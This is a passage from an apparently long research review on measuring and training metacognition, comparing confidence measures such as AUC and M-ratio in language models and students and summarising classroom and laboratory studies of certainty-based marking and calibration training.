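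In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev measured this effect in three large datasets from people doing two-choice tasks. AUC was higher on easier questions by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, where 0.8 usually counts as a large difference. A study that reports a higher AUC as evidence of better self-knowledge therefore has to show that accuracy stayed about the same. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) kept accuracy about the same by training models towards their own most common answers instead of the correct ones.

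### M-ratio

Psychologists designed the M-ratio to account for differences in accuracy. It compares how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones with how well it could separate them, given how good they are at the task.

The calculation comes from signal detection theory. Take a student who has to say whether statements are true or false. The theory assumes that each statement gives the student some amount of evidence, and that they answer "true" when it passes a certain point. The evidence from true statements follows one bell curve and the evidence from false statements follows another. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′:

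d′ = z(share of true statements called true) − z(share of false statements called true)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A student who answers "true" to 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2.

If this student's confidence ratings used all the evidence behind the answers, their AUC would be about 0.80. Suppose it is only 0.66, the AUC of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1. The student's meta-d′ is then 1, because meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the same confidence ratings. In practice, researchers estimate meta-d′ from the whole pattern of ratings, not from the AUC alone. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, which for this student is 1/2, or 0.5.

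An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a value above 1 means that confidence draws on information that did not affect the answer. For instance, a student might remember a relevant fact just after answering.

The correction works fairly well. In Rahnev's comparison of easy and hard questions, the M-ratio was only 0.18 standard deviations lower on the easy ones. The correction can also change which model ranks higher. Servajean and Servajean found that DeepSeek's model had a higher AUC but a lower M-ratio when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral's did when telling speech from writing.

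M-ratio has serious limits, though. In *Sensory Noise Increases Metacognitive Efficiency*, Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev trained 12 people for a week to spot a faint pattern. They got better at the task, but their M-ratio fell. The researchers attribute this to random error that affects confidence ratings on top of the error that affects the answers. Practice reduced only the error in the answers, so d′ rose faster than meta-d′. A course that taught students a lot of physiology could lower their M-ratio in the same way, without making them worse at judging their answers.

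Rahnev also found that the M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, and recommends tasks on which people get more than about 69% right. Each person needs to answer at least 100 questions. Even with 400, people's scores on different days agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.42 where 1 would be perfect. That is a weak basis for judging one student's self-knowledge worse than another's. The method also assumes questions of roughly equal difficulty, which few exams have, and Rahnev warns that mixing conditions can inflate the scores.

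Open-ended questions are a bigger problem for research on language models, because such questions have no pair of options from which to calculate d′. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first treated "right" and "wrong" as the two options, then abandoned the approach. It calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the M-ratio was bound to be close to 1.

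Cacioli now measures by what percentage the confidence figures reduce uncertainty about which answers are right. The result is 0% for student A and about 17% for both B and C. This measure works with any kind of question, but it doesn't completely replace the M-ratio, because a low score can still reflect ignorance of the subject. Even an ideal judge would score zero if they had to guess every answer.

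All these measures also depend on accurate marking. Cacioli's automatic marker rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because the models had put the answer inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped from first to third of four.

### Three explanations for an improvement

If a student's confidence ratings improve over a term while their accuracy stays the same, they may have relabelled the same judgements with better ratings, such as B instead of C.

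They may instead have learned to predict difficulty, like the student who gives low confidence to every question about kidneys. If half of A's questions were about kidneys, and A usually got half of those right, A could match B by writing 50% on those questions and 90% on the others, which would raise the AUC from 0.50 to 0.74. A classmate who had seen A's old test papers could have written the same numbers.

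The student may instead have privileged access, which is information about their own answer that an outside observer of the same question cannot get. They might notice that the answer to one kidney question came to mind at once, and that they wavered between two options on another. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to knowing that you are hungry without having to watch your own behaviour. It also describes a language model that correctly reported its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Another model that read the same text could work out the temperature just as well, so the correct report was not evidence of privileged access, even though the first model seemed to be examining itself.

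These explanations lead to different predictions about what an improvement should look like.

| Test | Relabelling | Difficulty prediction | Privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Improves | Improves | May improve |
| Discrimination | Stays the same | Improves between questions, but not between answers to the same question | Improves even between answers to the same question |
| Another way of asking | No gain | Gain carries over for familiar kinds of question | Gain carries over if both ways use the same signal |
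| Outside predictor | Comparison with outsider's discrimination stays the same | Outsider with the same questions and past results does as well | Outsider does worse |
| Changing internal signals | Confidence follows the same signal as before, on a new scale | Confidence follows signals about the question | Confidence follows signals about the model's own answer |

The explanations can all be true at once. In the same training run, a model might learn to state better confidence numbers, learn which subjects it is bad at, and make some use of a private signal. No single measure can show how much each contributes.

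Calibration is the least useful measure for identifying the cause, because relabelling and difficulty prediction both improve it and privileged access may too. A higher AUC at the same accuracy counts against pure relabelling, unless the model already had a signal that its old confidence figures didn't show. But it doesn't distinguish difficulty prediction from privileged access. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one right on the second. Its confidence is high for every answer to the first question and low for every answer to the second. The AUC is 0.90 over all 20 answers but 0.50 for each question separately.

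Researchers can control for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) takes pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. Students can't usefully answer the same exam question ten times, so studies of people have to use questions of similar difficulty. Predicting difficulty can't fully explain success on the same-question test, but success doesn't establish privileged access, because another person might also spot the wrong answer by reading it.

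Testing a model's confidence in a different format can expose mere relabelling. Steyvers and colleagues asked models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This task requires no percentages, so a model that had only learned to state better percentages should do no better at it. If the model does improve, the two tasks may share a signal, but that signal could still be about question difficulty. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have a useful signal but not have learned to apply it to the new task.

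The most direct test of privileged access is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outside model does, if the comparison is fair. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard method, in which researchers train both models to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same records of that behaviour. If the first model has private information about itself, it should make better predictions. It might also do better because it is more capable, so researchers need to compare it with strong outside models.

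In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations for the same question. If both kinds of probe predict equally well, the first model may still have private information about what it knows, because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions. On those questions, a probe could predict the first model's success by detecting whether the second model knew the answer. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

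A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds when it states its confidence. Researchers can test this by altering the relevant activations and seeing whether the stated confidence changes. For evidence of privileged access, they have to alter a signal about how the model reached its answer while keeping the question and the written answer the same. They also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might affect the stated confidence.

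## What classroom studies found

Most classroom studies of confidence-weighted grading have looked at whether it makes marks more reliable, whether students learn more, or whether they like it. Very few have tested whether it makes students better at judging their own answers, and controlled trials of this are hard to find.

### Reliability of marks

An exam is reliable if students would get much the same marks with a different set of questions on the same subject. To check this for the 17 medical exams at UCL, Gardner-Medwin compared students' scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions, and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a test's questions rank the students.

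| Measure | Ordinary marks | Certainty-based marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.887 | 0.924 |
| Correlation between halves, whole class | 0.814 | 0.859 |
| Correlation between halves, bottom third of class | 0.428 | 0.560 |

Across the whole class, an ordinarily marked exam would need roughly 40% to 55% more questions to be as reliable as one with certainty-based marking, according to the usual formula relating reliability to length. The improvement in reliability was largest in the bottom third, where examiners have to decide who fails.

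Most of the extra reliability of certainty-based scores probably comes from measuring knowledge more precisely. Consistent differences in students' boldness could also raise reliability, because they would affect scores on both halves of the exam. But boldness alone would not help predict ordinary scores, and the certainty-based score on one half predicted the ordinary score on the other half slightly better than the ordinary score did, with a correlation of 0.829 compared with 0.814. If both kinds of score measured exactly the same ability, the correlation should be about 0.836 (the square root of 0.814 × 0.859), which is close to the observed value.

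These figures also exclude most of the effect of poor calibration. Where a student had too many or too few right answers for a confidence level, Gardner-Medwin recalculated the mark as if the student had chosen the best level. Adjustments for overconfidence exceeded 2% on only 3.1% of papers, while those for underconfidence exceeded 2% on 18%. So the gain in reliability must come mainly from how students sorted their answers by confidence. This is evidence that their confidence was informative, but it doesn't show that the scheme had taught them to sort better. They had already practised with the scheme, and Gardner-Medwin gives no figures from before that practice.

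Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, marked 935 papers from ten epidemiology exams in Tehran using both methods. The exams took place over one semester and didn't count towards students' progress. Under certainty-based marking, right answers earned 1, 2 or 3 marks at low, moderate and high certainty, and wrong ones lost 0, 1 or 2. The average score was 12.3 out of 20 with certainty-based marking and 13.1 with number right scoring. With a pass mark of 10 for both, 85 papers passed only under number right scoring and 34 passed only under certainty-based marking.

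Rashidi and colleagues conclude that certainty-based marking raised average scores and pass rates, but their results show that the pass rate fell from 84.9% to 79.5%. They suggest that the new marking may have identified lucky guessers, but acknowledge that they had no independent measure of competence to check this. Some students may also have failed because they honestly reported moderate certainty. A student with a probability p of being right expects p marks at low certainty, 3p − 1 at moderate and 5p − 2 at high. All three are equal at p = 50%. Below that, low is best, and above it, high is best, so moderate is never the best choice. For example, a student who is 70% sure expects 1.1 marks for choosing moderate and 1.5 for choosing high.

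### Learning

The main school trial found no effect on attainment. Foster recruited teachers through mathematics networks and Twitter, and 55 schools got in touch, but only four provided complete data. Pupils aged 11 to 13 rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 in their regular class tests and worked out their scores with the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. 192 pupils did this, while 283 carried on as usual. Foster compared how much the two groups' marks changed between ordinary school exams before and after the trial. In the three schools with more comparison pupils than needed, Foster selected those whose earlier marks were closest to the confidence group's.

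| School | Duration | Pupils analysed (confidence / usual) | Effect on attainment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 weeks | 55 / 55 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 term | 77 / 57 | 0.03 |
| C | 2 terms | 28 / 28 | −0.13 |
| D | 3 terms | 32 / 32 | −0.17 |

The combined effect was d = −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.19), where d is the difference between the groups' average gains in standard deviations. Foster also calculated a Bayes factor of 8.48, meaning the data were about eight times as likely if the method made no difference as if it made some. However, the alternative hypothesis assumed a 50% chance of an effect larger than 0.7 standard deviations, which would be enormous for a small change to class tests. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit or harm, but a benefit of 0.1 standard deviations would fit the data well and could be worthwhile for a method that costs almost nothing.

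The published averages are also inconsistent. In schools A, C and D, the comparison pupils' published average gain differs by two to four percentage points from the gain calculated from their average marks before and after. Using the calculated gain reverses the direction of the effect in all three schools, but the combined effect remains close to zero.

Foster could not check how often teachers used the method, and the teachers' only guidance was a sheet of paper. Schools chose which classes would take part, so the groups may have differed in ways that earlier marks don't capture. Foster suggests that occasional ratings in class tests may be too small a change to affect general exams.

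In *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues also found that university students' final exam scores did not improve when their practice tests included certainty ratings, though the students thought more highly of the course. The study used a crossover design, in which groups of students take turns with the method.

Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, did find a learning benefit with a different kind of test. They asked 150 undergraduates to read passages about Saturn and Yellowstone National Park. After each passage, one group took an ordinary multiple-choice test, another took a confidence-weighted test, and the rest played Tetris. The confidence-weighted test put three options at the corners of a triangle. Students could mark a corner if they were sure, or a spot between two corners if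 they were torn between those options. A sure answer earned 3 points if right and lost 10 if wrong. A spot between the right option and a wrong one earned 1 or 2 points or lost 1, depending on how close it was to the right option. A spot between the two wrong options lost 10.

A few minutes later, all the students answered 20 new questions without any options to choose from. Those who had taken a test had already seen the right answers there, as wrong options. The confidence-weighted group got 42% right, the ordinary test group 35% and the Tetris group 25%. The psychologists think the triangle encouraged students to recall why each wrong option was wrong.

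A second experiment, with 111 students in the analysis, added a group who took the ordinary test and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They later got 32% right, compared with 33% for the ordinary test alone and 41% for the triangle test. Rating confidence therefore did not improve learning by itself. But students gave their ratings after they could no longer change their answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The triangle test's benefit could have come from comparing the options, from fear of losing 10 points, or from both. This matters for classrooms because under the London scheme and Foster's rule, students report only how sure they are of the answer they have chosen.

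### Students' opinions

Students generally like confidence-weighted grading when little depends on it. In Foster's earlier single-lesson survey of 345 school pupils, 106 wrote positive comments and 28 wrote negative ones. The two groups had almost identical average scores, so the critics weren't just the pupils who had done badly. Only five pupils said the ratings had made them think more about their answers.

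*The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) examined the method's reliability and, over five weeks, students' opinions of it. Schoendorfer and Emmett (2012) asked medical students at the University of Queensland whether the method improved their learning. According to Rashidi and colleagues, those students were positive about it but still didn't want to take exams in that format. In Tehran, just under half of survey respondents thought certainty-based marking made final scores fair. Two thirds wanted no penalty for wrong answers given with high certainty, although those penalties make bluffing risky.

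The most enthusiastic claims about self-awareness come from *Certainty-based marking in multiple-choice assessments in physiology*. In this study, 195 first-year medical students in Manipal, India, answered 15 questions before and after one small-group teaching session. Afterwards, 86% said they were better at recognising gaps in their knowledge, and 86% felt more aware of their progress. According to the abstract's conclusion, the method "enhanced students' metacognitive awareness" (awareness of their own thinking).

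Such answers are weak evidence that students judge themselves more accurately. A student with poor self-knowledge may also misjudge whether it has improved. Students who have just learned which questions they got wrong will feel more aware of their gaps, and ordinary marking with feedback might produce the same feeling. In the survey, 78% of students also said that thinking about their certainty had led them to change answers. This suggests they paid attention to the ratings, but changing an answer shows good judgement only if the new one is more likely to be right.

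The Los Angeles experiment shows that students can also underestimate how much a test helped them. Those who took the triangle test leaned slightly towards disagreeing that it had helped them on the final test, although they did much better than students who had taken no earlier test.

### Measured calibration and discrimination

Foster's 2021 trial measured only attainment, but Foster planned to test whether pupils' calibration improved in schools that kept using the method. Loughborough University's *Students' confidence in mathematics*, a later summary of this research, reports that poor calibration is hard to improve and that consistent use of the method had not yet improved it. The summary suggests that teachers may need training. It gives no figures, so a small improvement may have gone undetected. The result may also be weak evidence about the London scheme, because pupils who learned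 to exploit Foster's linear rule would write 10 more often and become less well calibrated.

The students in Manipal improved on the study's "certainty indices" between the two tests. But they were taught the topic in between, and the abstract mentions no comparison group. Their confidence may have matched their answers better simply because they knew more physiology.

Larger studies have mostly measured students' confidence without following how it changed. At Paris Diderot University, 842 second- and third-year medical students rated their confidence on 12 tests of 15 to 30 questions each, giving 106,806 answers in total. The university added 0.2 points for high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and deducted 0.3 for high confidence in a wrong one. Students kept the higher of their adjusted and unadjusted totals, so the ratings could not lower their grade. The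 study had no control group.

When the top fifth of students in Paris said they were very confident, their answers were fully right 80% of the time, compared with 44% for the bottom fifth. But the top fifth reported low confidence in only 21% of their wrong answers, while the bottom fifth did so for 35%. The researchers worry that when these strong students become doctors, they may be dangerously sure of their mistakes. However, well-calibrated students could show the same pattern. A student who is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence will be highly confident in every mistake.

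Third-year students in Paris matched their confidence to their answers more often than second-years did. The two groups were different students at different stages of medical school, so the gap may not be due to practice.

Karlsson and Lunander's exam in Örebro, Sweden, used a proper scoring rule, but the 126 students took it only once. The typical student was well calibrated overall, with a median gap of one percentage point between average confidence and accuracy. Half of the students fell between 8 points underconfident and 12 points overconfident. That spread may exaggerate how badly they judged themselves, because with 20 questions, luck alone would commonly move a student's share of right answers by about 11 points in either direction.

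Karlsson and Lunander estimated that the median student lost about one point out of a possible 20 through misjudged confidence. Students who knew more tended to lose less this way (rank correlation 0.33). Students were overconfident when they gave high ratings and underconfident when they gave low ones, but this could partly reflect random error, because some very high ratings are too high by chance and some very low ones are too low.

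Foster's survey was similarly limited because it covered a single lesson. Pupils with more right answers were more confident on average, with a correlation of 0.55, which Foster took as a sign of good calibration. But the correlation would be the same if every pupil had overstated their confidence by the same amount. It also compares one pupil with another, so it doesn't show whether an individual pupil could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

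A stronger study would follow the same students over several tests. *Tracking self-monitoring of medical students as insightfulness, safety and efficiency* (Tweed, Willink and Wilkinson, 2024) considers how to do this with progress tests in which medical students rate their certainty in each answer. Researchers would still need a comparison group to tell whether the grading caused any change.

### Predictions and feedback without confidence-weighted marks

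In many other classroom studies, students predict their exam grade and later see how close they were. Their confidence doesn't affect their marks, or earns at most a small bonus, so these studies help show what feedback and reflection can do on their own.

In *Improving Calibration Accuracy Through Performance Feedback*, Nederhand (2018) followed 219 pupils aged 12 to 16 at a Dutch school for a year. They came from nine classes with the same French teacher. After each French exam, the pupils estimated their grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Nederhand randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions. In the first, pupils only made estimates. In the second, they also calculated the difference between their estimate and their grade when they got it back. In the third, they did both and wrote about how they had made the estimate and, if it was off by at least half a point, why.

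At the start, the pupils' estimates were off by about one grade point on average. They became slightly more accurate over the year, by an estimated 0.03 points per measurement, and the improvement was similar in all three conditions. Nederhand therefore detected no added benefit from calculating the error or reflecting on it. All the pupils made estimates, got their grades back and discussed the exam in class, so any of these could have contributed to the improvement, as could growing familiarity with the teacher's exams.

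Nederhand's review of earlier research describes mixed results. In one course, students took 13 tests and received a grade for each but didn't get better at predicting their results, apparently because they relied on their previous predictions instead of their previous grades. Predictions improved in some other courses. In two studies, only the stronger students' predictions improved, and in another, the weaker students' predictions got worse.

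Rewards alone don't seem to make students' predictions more accurate either. Miller and Geraci, whose work Nederhand includes among the successes, offered students extra credit for predicting their exam scores accurately. Predictions did not improve when students received little feedback. When the feedback was more concrete, the weaker students' predictions improved, but their exam scores did not.

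Studies of biology courses also reached different conclusions. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* (2019) found that 310 students overestimated their scores on the first exam, and that the weakest students made the largest errors. Students whose teachers explicitly taught them ways to evaluate themselves improved compared with students in other sections. But *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* (Osterhage, 2021) found that both weak and strong students in the same kind of course remained miscalibrated despite feedback from practice tests.

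Students in a semester-long genetics course predicted their exam results and wrote reflections after receiving their grades. As a group, they were no better at predicting by the end. Those who stopped overestimating themselves also got better results, but this doesn't show that better self-knowledge helped them learn, because a higher exam score reduces an overestimate even if the student makes the same prediction every time.

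These studies suggest that seeing a grade is often not enough to improve students' predictions of their grades, and that teaching students how to evaluate themselves or giving them more specific feedback may help. Confidence-weighted grading can provide such feedback, because students see which confident answers were wrong. But a predicted exam grade is a single number for the whole exam, so it can show whether students are too optimistic but not whether they can tell which of their answers are wrong. Even a method that reliably improves these predictions might therefore not improve discrimination.

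### How calibration can improve without better self-knowledge

A student who states the same confidence on two exams may be overconfident on the first but look well calibrated on the second because the questions are easier or the student has studied more. Students in a course can therefore seem to get better at knowing what they know when the exams have only become easier. Measuring discrimination with AUC doesn't solve the problem, because AUC also tends to rise with accuracy.

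Students can also get used to the scale. At first, a student using the London scheme might choose level 3 whenever an answer feels right. After losing six marks a few times, the student might reserve level 3 for the answers that feel most certain and use level 2 for the rest. The student may have felt these differences in certainty all along and learned only which level to choose for each.

Chance can mislead researchers too, especially when they single out the students who did worst on the first exam. Some of them were unlucky with the questions and will score higher next time. If they make the same prediction again, they will seem less overconfident.

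A fair test would give two groups of students the same teaching and practice questions, and tell both groups which answers were right. All the students would state their confidence in each answer, but it would affect the marks of only one group. Both groups would later answer new questions and state their confidence again, this time with no effect on anyone's marks. If the group previously graded on confidence then had better discrimination at similar accuracy, the grading would be the likely cause. The researchers would also have to compare answers to questions of similar difficulty, to rule out the possibility that students were only predicting which questions were hard.

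## What laboratory training of self-monitoring found

In a laboratory, researchers can adjust a task's difficulty as people practise to keep their accuracy about the same. If people's confidence then becomes a better guide to which of their answers are right, greater knowledge can't be the reason. Classroom studies rarely have this control.

*Training for Calibration* (1980), by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, reports the best-known early attempt at such training. In each of 11 sessions, participants made 200 judgments of the probability that their answers were right, then received detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback, and it carried over to only some other tasks. Participants may have quickly learned to judge their own answers better, or they may simply have seen from their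 first results that they should report different probabilities.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, criticised this and other early experiments for lacking a comparable control group and not ruling out changes in accuracy. In one of them, from 1958, people who received feedback also said they felt much more enthusiastic about the experiment, so they may simply have tried harder.

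### Points for accurate confidence

Carpenter and colleagues recruited 102 adults online and analysed the results of 61 who completed all ten sessions. In the main task, people chose which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). The images became dimmer when people did well and brighter when they made mistakes, which kept accuracy near 75%.

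The first session measured everyone's starting point on this task and on a memory task, in which they chose which of two images they had seen before. Eight training sessions followed, each with 270 brightness judgements. After every 27 judgements, people saw how many points they had earned. The 32 people in the control group earned points for coping with dimmer images, while the 29 in the trained group earned points for accurate confidence, calculated as one minus the Brier score. The last session repeated both tasks without points.

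People believed a good score could win them a cash bonus, but the researchers awarded the bonuses more or less at random so both groups would be equally motivated. Only the points depended on how accurate people's confidence was.

The trained group's Brier-based score improved between the first and last sessions, while the control group's got worse. The trained group's M-ratio, which measures discrimination relative to what someone's task skill allows, also rose, but the control group's did not change significantly. Half the people had trained on words and half on shapes, and both improvements carried over to the type of image they had not practised with.

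The Brier-based score also improved by a similar amount on the memory task, which nobody had practised. The paper's claim that training improves self-monitoring in general rests on this result. It is unclear whether the gain in M-ratio carried over to memory. The Bayes factor for a difference between the two tasks was 1.18, where 1 means that the data support both possibilities equally.

People can raise the Brier-based score, which Carpenter and colleagues call a measure of calibration, without improving their discrimination. The formula treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time averages 0.64 if they always choose 2 and 0.81 if they always choose 3. Choosing higher ratings would also help on any task with similar accuracy, and the researchers aimed for about 75% on the memory task with shapes too. Improvement on both tasks is therefore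 weak evidence of a general gain in self-knowledge.

Some other evidence suggests that self-monitoring draws on shared abilities. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that people's metacognitive efficiency in one area partly predicted their efficiency in others, and cited this as support for the idea that training could transfer. But people may do well in several areas for many reasons, such as paying closer attention, so the finding doesn't show that practice in one area helps in another.

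### A new reading of the scale

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the original data and found that the trained group's M-ratio had already risen relative to the control group's by the second session, which was the first day of training. From then until the last session, they found no significant difference in how the two groups changed. The trained group's average confidence rose even faster, jumping between the last five judgements of the first session and the first five of the second.

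Two things had changed between those sessions. People could now earn points, and earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward can raise confidence by itself. The trained group had also learned how the formula would treat their ratings.

| Rating | Label in the first session | Probability in the original formula | Probability in Rouy and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low confidence | 0% | 50% |
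| 2 | Low confidence | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | High confidence | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | Very high confidence | 100% | 100% |

With two options, someone who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right. In the first session, such a person would naturally choose 1, but under the original formula, 1 meant they were sure they had chosen wrongly, which people seldom are in a task like this. Someone guessing would have scored better by choosing 2 or 3, and someone with a reasonable hunch by choosing 3 or 4.

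Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They artificially raised the ratings from the first session and recalculated the results. The Brier-based score improved but the M-ratio fell, so a simple rise in confidence couldn't explain the higher M-ratio in the experiment. Rouy and colleagues reply that a rise in confidence could have other effects that this simulation missed. People who mostly use two ratings may apply them more consistently than people who use four. Other research suggests that people draw the line between high levels of confidence less consistently than between low ones, so merging the high levels could raise the M-ratio without any improvement in judgement.

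The two teams also disagree about the timing. Carpenter and colleagues report that M-ratio rose gradually over the eight training sessions and changed most after the jump in confidence. They suggest that people first changed how they used the scale and then learned to reserve high ratings for correct answers. The reanalysis found no reliable increase after the first day of training, but its evidence against one was modest. The data were about 2.5 to 4 times as likely if the groups had changed equally during that period as if they had changed by different amounts.

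Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with both problems fixed, after registering their methods and hypothesis in advance. People earned points in all ten sessions, and the formula treated a rating of 1 as a 50% chance of being right. This time, the trained group's M-ratio did not rise relative to the control group's. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one, which the researchers describe as moderate evidence.

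The replication has serious weaknesses. Sixty-nine people began it, but only 18 remained in the analysis, mainly because of technical problems, dropouts and accuracy that was too high or too low. The plan allowed for up to 100 people but called for stopping once the evidence was strong enough in either direction, which it was at the first check. With so few people, a few unusual results could have made a large difference.

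The researchers also did not recruit a new control group, and instead compared their 18 people with the 32 controls from the original experiment. Those controls could not earn points in their first or last session, so the groups differed in more than the training. The new group's M-ratio also started somewhat higher than the original trained group's, perhaps because people were already earning points. Rouy and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left little room for improvement. If people learn to monitor themselves better within minutes of understanding the reward, the researchers would have counted that improvement as part of the starting level.

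Using M-ratio also makes the results of both experiments less certain. People made only 108 judgements on each version of each task before and after training, and Rahnev's comparison of measures found that a person's M-ratio is unreliable even with 400 judgements. Averaging over a group reduces this problem, but less for a group as small as 18.

The replication gives good reason to doubt that the original training improved discrimination, though it is too small to rule out a modest effect. It doesn't raise the same doubt about the improvement in the Brier-based score. The two teams agree that people's use of the scale changed but disagree about whether anything else changed.

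### Feedback on right and wrong answers

A much larger study supports the more sceptical view. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two experiments with 518 adults in total. About half got feedback after every answer on a visual task, and the others got none. Some people trained for seven days. Feedback improved calibration and made people less likely to favour one of the two possible answers regardless of what they saw. It had no effect on how well they did the task or on metacognitive sensitivity (another name for discrimination).

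Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy, which could include using the top confidence rating less often. To get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, people would have to notice something different about the wrong ones, and feedback on the answer doesn't identify that difference.

People received feedback on their answers but no score for their confidence, so this was not quite a test of confidence-weighted grading. A reward that depends on confidence might give them more reason to examine each judgement. But the feedback did let them check their ratings, and they used it to improve their calibration.

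Practice without a reward for confidence had similar effects in *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*. People got better at a visual task and became more confident at about the same rate, but their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones significantly better than before.

Calibration can improve without feedback. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports an experiment with 164 people, half of whom received feedback. Participants underestimated their performance by an average of 14.5 points at first and 6.3 points by the end. Underconfidence fell significantly in both groups, though by different amounts, and some remained in each. Someone who measured only the group with feedback would have attributed some of the effect of practice to the feedback.

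### When to withhold an answer

On a test with negative marking, students have to decide which answers to risk. They can decide poorly because they can't tell which answers are likely to be right, or because they are too cautious. In *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013) designed three experiments to test what happens when students correct only their caution.

Students at the University of Southampton answered every question on a general-knowledge test and put each answer in a "go for points" or "guess" column. In the first two experiments, a "go for points" answer earned one mark if right and lost one if wrong, while guesses scored nothing. After each test, the researchers calculated how many answers the student should have put under "guess" to get the best score. The student then had to move answers between the columns until the "guess" column held that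 number, but could not change any answers.

| | Experiment 1: true/false | Experiment 2: two options |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 24 | 48 |
| Answers withheld before feedback | 32% | 24% |
| Best share to withhold | 12% | 10% |
| Marks per question before feedback | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Marks per question after feedback | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Marks per question if every answer counted | 0.45 | 0.58 |

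The students had been much too cautious, and their scores rose when they risked more answers. They also did better than they would have by risking every answer. In the second experiment, 57% of the answers they had withheld at first were right, compared with 41% of those they still withheld after feedback. So when they had to risk more answers, they tended to pick the ones more likely to be right. They already had some ability to judge those answers but hadn't made full use of it.

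The feedback improved students' scores without improving their discrimination. Students could not change their answers, so their knowledge stayed the same, and they learned from the feedback only how many answers to withhold. The average improvement across the three experiments would have moved a student up 11 percentile places if nobody else had received the feedback.

In the first two experiments, students were as cautious on the next test as before. Arnold and colleagues suspected that students saw the advice as a comment on one test, not on their general habits. So in the third experiment, they took the best number from a first test and made 24 students apply it to a second. On a third test, with no further guidance, these students withheld fewer answers than on either earlier test. Another 24 students, who received no feedback, did not change.

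That is weak evidence of lasting learning. The change was significant in one group and not in the other, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two groups' changes. The questions in this experiment had four options and a smaller penalty. Students who followed the feedback scored no better than they would have by risking every answer, so anything that encouraged them to risk more answers might have worked as well.

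### Evidence that discrimination can improve

The strongest recent evidence for real improvement comes from *Improving metacognitive ability with practice* (Boundy-Singer, Raj G P and colleagues, 2024), a short conference paper on six experiments with 46 people in total. People judged, for example, which way a pattern tilted, and said whether their confidence was high or low. A right answer earned more with high confidence than with low, but a wrong answer with high confidence brought a penalty.

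The researchers measured improvement with a mathematical model of how people form confidence. In this model, a person compares the strength of what they saw with an estimate of how reliable their perception is. The more this estimate varies, the less useful their confidence becomes. The researchers call this variation "meta-uncertainty" and let it change during each experiment. Meta-uncertainty fell significantly in the experiments where people learned how much they had earned.

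The M-ratio did not change significantly in the same data. Boundy-Singer and colleagues argue that it is too crude to detect learning over a few hundred judgements. In simulations, the change in M-ratio between the first and last quarters of the experiment was almost uncorrelated with how much the simulated people had learned (−0.01). The correlation for Boundy-Singer and colleagues' own measure was 0.77, but this measure had an advantage because the simulated people were generated with a version of the same model. Real people may not form confidence the way the model assumes.

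Meta-uncertainty seemed to fall more when people got immediate feedback. In the first experiment, where people saw their reward after every judgement, the median fall was 4.90. It was 1.19 when they saw their rewards only after every 50 judgements, and a non-significant 0.11 when they never saw them. These results fit the idea that reward helps people learn. Delayed feedback might also help explain the weak results of the earlier training, in which people saw their points only after every 27 judgements. But the experiments averaged fewer than eight people each, and the differences between them were only just significant.

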